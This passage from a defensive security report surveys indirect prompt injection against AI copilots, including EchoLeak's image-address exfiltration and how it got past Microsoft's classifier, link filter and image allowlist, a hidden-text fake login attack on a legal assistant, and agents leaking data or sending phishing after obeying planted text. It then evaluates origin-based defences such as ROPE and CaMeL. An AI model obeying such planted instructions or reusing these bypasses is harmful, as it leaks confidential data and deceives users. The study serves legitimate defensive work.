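| Best product picked, under attack | 73.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% |
| Best product picked, no attack | 100% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Attacker's product picked, metric on two sites | 18.8% | 17.5% | 6.9% |

The single-source label helped a little and did no harm when there was no attack. Its effect was small partly because the software applied it in only 21.2% of the attacked runs, as many agents found the attacker's pages through an ordinary search. The label also nearly stopped working when the attacker mentioned the metric on a second website, because two sites looked like independent confirmation.

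Requiring several sources cut the attack's success by more than half, but largely because the agent answered less often. It gave no top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. An analyst may be better off hearing that the evidence is too thin than getting a wrong recommendation, so the lower accuracy somewhat overstates the harm.

These results apply only partly to a graded allowlist. The corpus was artificial, with invented products and pages written by a language model, and the figures in the table come from only two models. An allowlist would mark every unlisted page, however the copilot found it, so it could catch attacks that the single-source label missed. But it would also mark many legitimate pages, and might make the copilot decline to answer as often as the stricter instruction did.

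Any version that counts websites instead of independent sources would still have the second-site problem. To tell whether sites are independent, a person often has to find out who paid for each page and where its figures came from.

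## Leaks and unwanted actions, and the origin rules that block them

A source allowlist has to let in supplier B's report, along with any instruction in it. If the copilot can only read that report and write text for the analyst, the worst result is a bad memo. If it can also search the firm's files, load web pages, send email or update purchasing records, the instruction could cause a leak or an unwanted payment.

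Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, divides the possible damage into data leaks and unintended actions. Planted text might make an assistant leak confidential data by putting it in the address of an image, which the user's browser loads automatically, or in a link that the user clicks. The assistant might also send the data out of the firm with one of its tools. An assistant that can send email could take an unintended action such as sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. These messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

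Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, malicious outside text and a way to send data out. To compare the suppliers, the copilot has to read A's and C's confidential reports as well as B's untrusted one, so the firm can't avoid the first two, but it can still remove the third.

### A false login page in a legal research tool

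Vincent is an AI assistant for lawyers made by vLex, a company that Clio bought for $1 billion. In December 2025, according to the law firm Jones Walker, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that a document uploaded to Vincent could produce a false login page. (One of the detectors tested on résumés has the same name as the company.)

PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes an attack on Vincent, vLex's AI assistant. The researchers hid an invented witness quote in white text at the bottom of a document, and the quote contained web-page code. When a user asked Vincent to list the document's direct quotes, the answer included the invented one, and the user's browser ran the code as if it belonged to Vincent's own page. A copy of the vLex login screen then covered the chat, and anything the user typed into it went to the researchers'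 server.

The fault was in the software that displayed the answer, because it let the browser treat the model's output as code. Displaying the output as plain text prevents this, whatever the document contains. A model trained to ignore commands in documents would have had nothing to refuse, because the hidden text contained no commands for the model and Vincent only supplied the quotes the user asked for.

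PromptArmor also got Vincent's answers to run scripts in the user's browser. Vincent stores its chats, so a script could run again each time someone opened the chat. The script might also let an attacker act as the user and read client data. The researchers reported no way to run code on vLex's servers or take data from other customers. vLex updated the product as PromptArmor recommended before the article was published, but the article does not list the changes.

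PromptArmor advises firms to limit who can see collections that contain untrusted documents and to forbid uploads from unverified internet sources. The second measure would not block B's report, because the firm requested it from a known supplier.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data just by sending an employee an email. Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject and Copilot's search retrieved it. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information it had available into the address of an image in its answer. When the browser loaded the image, it sent that information to the attacker, without the employee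 clicking anything.

To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered several common workplace subjects and repeated the instructions under each one. They also told the reader never to refer to the email, so Copilot's answer did not cite it.

Microsoft had safeguards at several points, and the attack got past all of them:

- A classifier was supposed to catch planted instructions, but the researchers worded the email as though they were addressing its human recipient.
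- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request.

The image rule failed because the browser checked the address it contacted, but not where the service at that address then sent the request. A source allowlist can fail in the same way when an approved address redirects elsewhere.

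Ravia writes that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched for the answer, and that no administrator setting could have prevented it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users did not need to act, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

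Microsoft's exact changes are less clear. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the alternative form of link from incoming outside content, and that the patches "reportedly" introduced options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts.

A shared file can carry an injected prompt just as an email can. Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes an attack on ChatGPT through a document shared to the victim's Google Drive. The document looked like a company's policy on meetings but contained a 300-word prompt in white, size-one type.

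### Blocking the effect instead of the text

Microsoft distinguishes defences that make an attack less likely to succeed from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack can't succeed. A classifier is the first kind, while refusing to load any outside image is deterministic because it works even if the model follows the planted text. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route, and it later blocked certain untrusted links. But EchoLeak showed that such a guarantee covers only the routes that the developer has identified and fully closed.

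Origin rules apply the same idea to a copilot's tools. The system labels each piece of content with its origin and restricts what outside text can make the copilot do. Since the label is not part of the text, B can't change it by writing that its report comes from the analyst. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) shows that text hidden inside an image can escape labelling unless the system labels it when software decodes it.

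*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces these defences to the reference monitor, a 1970s idea for a small program that checks every action against a policy. It also warns against trusting the published results too quickly. Earlier defences, which relied on the model or on a filter, looked nearly perfect against fixed sets of attacks. When other researchers adapted their attacks to 12 of these defences, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

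### How ROPE checks an email

ROPE (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement) checks the values that an agent passes to its tools. Before anyone uses the system, its operator lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, and marks the inputs through which an attacker could do harm. Each of these inputs gets a default rule about where its value may come from. *ROPE* defines a small set of such rules. In the supplier comparison, they might apply like this:

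| Rule | Values it accepts | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | Those in the analyst's request or the analyst's own account identity | The colleague's email address |
| Named source | Also those from an authenticated sender named in the request | An address in the colleague's email, if the analyst says to use it |
| Own records | Those in the request or in the user's protected records | The account number of a supplier the firm has paid before |
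| Fixed value | One value, or a short list, set from the request | The supplier record to update |
| No value | None, unless the request names the target | Deleting a record |
| Free | Any value | The text of the memo |

Suppose the analyst asks the assistant to compare A, B and C, write a memo, and email it to a colleague whose address is in the request. B's report contains a planted instruction to also copy the memo to an outside address.

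First, a language model called the router reads the request, the list of sensitive inputs with their default rules, and some trusted facts about the analyst's account. It doesn't read any of the nine files, so B's instruction can't influence it. The router decides whether the task needs exceptions to the default rules. This task needs none, because the request already contains the colleague's address.

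Second, ordinary software combines the defaults and any exceptions into a policy, which stays fixed for the rest of the task. The copilot can still read the files in any order and change its plan.

Third, the system labels everything the copilot reads. It bases the labels on information from the platform, such as an email's authenticated sender, and ignores the text's description of itself. B's report is one block of text that anybody could have written into, so the system treats all of it as untrusted. If the copilot follows the planted instruction, it calls the email tool with two recipients. The software checks each address against the policy before the email goes out.

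ROPE allows a call to a tool *f* only if *v* ∈ Adm(*f*, *p*) for every sensitive input *p*, where *v* is the proposed value and Adm(*f*, *p*) is the set of values the rule accepts at that point in the task. For a list of recipients, every address must be in that set. The outside address is not in the request, so ROPE blocks the whole call, and the colleague gets the memo only if the copilot tries again without that address.

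The value must also match as a whole, so an address can't pass just because it is part of a longer trusted one. Because this last check doesn't use a language model, rewording the instruction can't get the outside address past it, though it might cause the copilot to attempt the call.

The same strictness blocks some legitimate requests. If the analyst asks the copilot to send a question to the contact listed in B's report, ROPE blocks the message even when the contact is genuine, because the address appears only in an untrusted file. In an example from the paper, a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number is only on the bill. ROPE blocks the payment because it can't distinguish the real account number from one inserted by an attacker. A firm would probably accept that inconvenience for supplier invoices, since a fraudster would plant a changed account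 number there.

### What ROPE achieved in tests

The main test used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks in software repositories, shopping and daily life. The tasks often require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. The researchers combined them with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases, and ran these on four models. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases with ROPE, compared with 49.6% on GPT-4o-mini without a defence.

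When there was no attack, ROPE reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 36.7%, a loss of about one in five. With DRIFT, the next best of the comparable defences, the agent completed 18.3%. DRIFT predicts the steps of a task from the request and often refuses legitimate steps that it did not predict.

The researchers also tried the adaptive attacks that Narisetty and colleagues call for, in which a program repeatedly rewrote each planted instruction to get past the defence in use. These attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% on the model Qwen3-235B, but had a negligible effect on ROPE.

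These results depend partly on the router, which was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. Cheaper routers relaxed the rules too often, and with Gemini 3 Flash as the router, the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to relax any default cut the rate to zero for every router, but with the cheaper ones the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks.

ROPE's formal guarantee requires that the platform's records of who sent what are accurate, that outsiders cannot write into the records the system trusts, and that the list of risky tools and inputs is complete. Accurate sender records depend on signatures and sender authentication, which can prove where a document came from but not that it is honest. The list of risky tools is easy to get wrong because some of them look harmless. For example, a tool for opening web pages can leak confidential data,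 because opening an address that contains the data sends it to whoever runs the site.

An agent can also leak data without calling a tool. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser displayed Copilot's answer. ROPE checks only tool calls, so a firm that uses it still has to stop its software from loading outside images or running code in answers.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which separates planning from reading (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the outside documents and returns the information the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

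In the supplier comparison, the program might extract the same facts from each file, draft the memo and email it to the colleague. An instruction in B's report can change what the reading model returns, but it can't add a step to the program.

The tags also record who may read each value, so CaMeL can stop some leaks that ROPE would allow. For example, suppose the analyst asks the copilot to email B a follow-up question, and planted text makes the copilot include A's confidential prices. ROPE would let the email through because B's address is in the request and ROPE allows the text of an email to come from any source. CaMeL could block it if the firm's policy bars B from reading anything from A's files.

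Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, an older benchmark, while under attack. An undefended agent completed 84%. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens.

CaMeL does much worse when the next step depends on what the agent reads. *ROPE* reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. The first model writes the program before any tool returns results, so it needs each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions. A comparison of nine known files is more predictable than most AgentDyn tasks, so CaMeL should suit it better, though nobody seems to have tested this.

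Small models have particular trouble writing the programs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 freely downloadable models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the models completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without CaMeL. On one model, 68% of the programs would not run. A firm that runs its copilot on its own computers for confidentiality may well be using a small model.

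Separating the two models is not enough without the policy checks. In tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), with CaMeL's policy checking switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With checking on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. *SoK* (2026) says that CaMeL assumes the request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. Data can still leak through side channels, or through transfers that the policy allows individually but that are harmful together.

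### Building origin into the model

ROPE and CaMeL control what the model can do without changing the model itself. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) instead change the model so that each token's origin affects how the model processes the text. They call the result a provenance-aware transformer, after the transformer design used in most language models.

The application gives every token one of four labels, for the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's input and other permitted content, or untrusted outside content. The model adds a learned signal for the label to its internal representation of the token. It also uses the labels in attention, the calculation that sets how much each token draws on the others. For a token *i* drawing on a token *j*, the attention score becomes

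*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The first term is the ordinary score, in which *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens and *d* is their length. The added term, *B*, depends only on the labels *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ. It starts at a large negative number when the model's answer or the user's text draws on untrusted content, and at zero for every other pair. Untrusted text therefore has very little influence on the answer, however that text is worded.

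Zhang, Huang and Gu added these parts to four existing models and trained them in two stages. The first stage teaches a model what the labels mean, and the second trains it to ignore instructions labelled as untrusted. On Llama 3 8B, planted instructions succeeded in 17% to 33% of cases across four test sets before the change, and in at most 0.7% afterwards. Two attacks designed with full access to the modified model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time. When the researchers switched off the attention term, the success rate rose to between 68% and 90%.

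These results are less useful for reading supplier documents because the researchers labelled the planted instruction as untrusted and the rest of the document as permitted, in both the training data and the matching test set. An analyst's firm doesn't know which sentence in B's report is planted. If it labels the whole report untrusted, the model also suppresses facts needed for the memo, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. If it labels the whole report permitted, the model treats the planted instruction as permitted too.

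The scanners described earlier might help here. If they find words in the extracted text that are missing from the visible page, the firm's software could label only those words untrusted. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it would not catch instructions in visible text. The firm would also need a model whose weights it can change, which rules out the leading commercial models.

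### A wrong memo sent to the right person

ROPE's threat model excludes attacks that mislead the user in the agent's reply. That exclusion matters more for a research copilot than for most agents, because a copilot's main product is a written judgement. If planted text makes the copilot leave out B's breach, ROPE still lets the email through because it goes to the colleague the analyst named, and that colleague receives a conclusion altered by the planted text.

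*ROPE* breaks down the 51 attacks that succeeded across AgentDyn and AgentDojo. In 23 of them, the agent's reply included a hotel that the planted text promoted, but the agent made no harmful tool call. Another 21 put harmful content into a message to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had left the agent to fill in a sensitive value from untrusted text.

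The 23 hotel cases are close to what supplier B wants. They all come from AgentDojo, as do the 21 cases of harmful message content. Only the seven cases of a delegated value come from AgentDyn. The rate of 0.2% to 0.3% on AgentDyn is therefore good evidence that ROPE prevents harmful actions, but no evidence that an agent's written conclusions stay accurate.

CaMeL doesn't cover this case either. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it explicitly doesn't aim to prevent misleading summaries. The reading model has to interpret B's report, and if planted text makes it return "no incidents", the rest of the program treats that answer like any other. The tag correctly records that the answer came from B's report, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was also about hotels. *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes that result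 to the scoring, which counted a verbatim quote from a hotel review as a successful attack. Some of ROPE's 23 cases could have the same explanation.

The provenance-aware transformer comes closer because its tests measure the content of answers instead of tool calls. It could stop a planted instruction from changing the memo if the instruction is labeled untrusted and the facts are not. It offers no useful protection against a false repair time, since the model can avoid the false figure only by ignoring that part of the report.

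| | ROPE | CaMeL | Provenance-aware transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Values passed to tools | Steps of the task, and where data may go | Influence of untrusted text on the model |
| What it needs | Reliable sender records and a complete list of risky tools | Trusted request, correct policies, known output formats | Correct labels and access to the model's weights |
| Copy of the memo to an outsider | Blocked | Blocked, with a suitable policy | Not tested |
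| Planted instruction changes the memo | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if only the instruction has the untrusted label |
| False statement changes the memo | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered if the model has to use the passage |

### Read-only copilots

A firm can get much of the same protection against unwanted actions by giving the copilot fewer tools. In the supplier comparison, the copilot can draft the memo and the analyst can send it. Without an email tool, the copilot can't follow a planted instruction to email a competitor. Microsoft's guidance for developers recommends giving agents only the privileges a task needs and removing them after each use.

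Data can still leak after the email tool is removed. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could not send emails on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, and the data left through an image instead. A read-only copilot should therefore also have no open web access while it handles confidential files, and it should show its answers as plain text, without outside images or active links. The analyst can use a separate session with no confidential files for web research.

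If a copilot does need to open web pages, the firm can check each address. Xu and colleagues built CapLite, a defence that blocks any address that does not appear in the user's request. Of 168 attacks that told an agent to open an attacker's address, 85 succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with CapLite. Like ROPE, CapLite does not protect the text of messages or the final answer.

Read access needs limits too, because a planted instruction can't make the copilot leak a contract it can't open. An assistant often has the same access as the employee who uses it, which can cover years of email and files. Microsoft recommends fine-grained permissions, and its customers can use sensitivity labels to block Copilot's access to certain files. For the supplier comparison, the copilot needs only the nine files and perhaps the analyst's notes.

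### A separate session for each supplier

Under the original arrangement, text in B's report can affect how the copilot describes A and C, and can expose their confidential reports. The firm can avoid both problems by processing each supplier's files in a separate session. B's session would contain only B's three files, so a planted instruction there could not leak A's prices or distort the summary of C.

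The analyst still has to combine the results. If each session produces a free-text summary, B's planted instruction could survive in the summary and affect the session that compares the three. A fixed form leaves much less room for an instruction. The form might have fields for the average repair time in days, whether the report discloses an incident, and the page number for each answer. The software can reject anything that isn't a number, a yes or no, or a page reference. B could still get a false value into its own row.

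Separate sessions work only if nothing carries over between them. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a cloud supplier to them. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes how outside text can persist in an agent's memory, a scheduled job or a saved file and cause harm long after it arrived. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent stores a note about an email that recommends a daily check and contains an attacker's web address. Days later, the owner asks for the check to be set up, and the agent uses that address.

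Maloyan and Namiot traced this route through the code of a real agent, OpenClaw, but have not measured how often such attacks succeed. Whatever the rate, the firm can easily take the precaution of switching off memory for supplier reviews and starting every session without stored notes.

### Human approval

If the copilot must send email or update records, the firm can require the analyst to approve each action. For example, Copilot in Outlook drafts a message, but the user has to send it.

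User approval helps only if the assistant doesn't carry out the action before the user approves it. Notion AI, an assistant in a document editor, saved its edits before the user approved them, which let a planted instruction leak data, according to PromptArmor's *Notion AI*. Notion has since fixed the flaw. The approval screen should also show the recipients, attachments and links taken directly from the pending action, because planted text could change a description written by the model.

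People may stop reading confirmation requests if there are too many. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, questions how far users are willing and able to intervene. Origin rules can reduce the number of confirmation requests. CapLite asks for confirmation only when a sensitive value, such as a recipient, is missing from the user's request. In the supplier comparison, the memo to the named colleague would go out without confirmation, and the analyst would be asked only about an unexpected address.

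An analyst can spot an unexpected address in a few seconds, but the approval screen wouldn't show that the memo leaves out B's breach.
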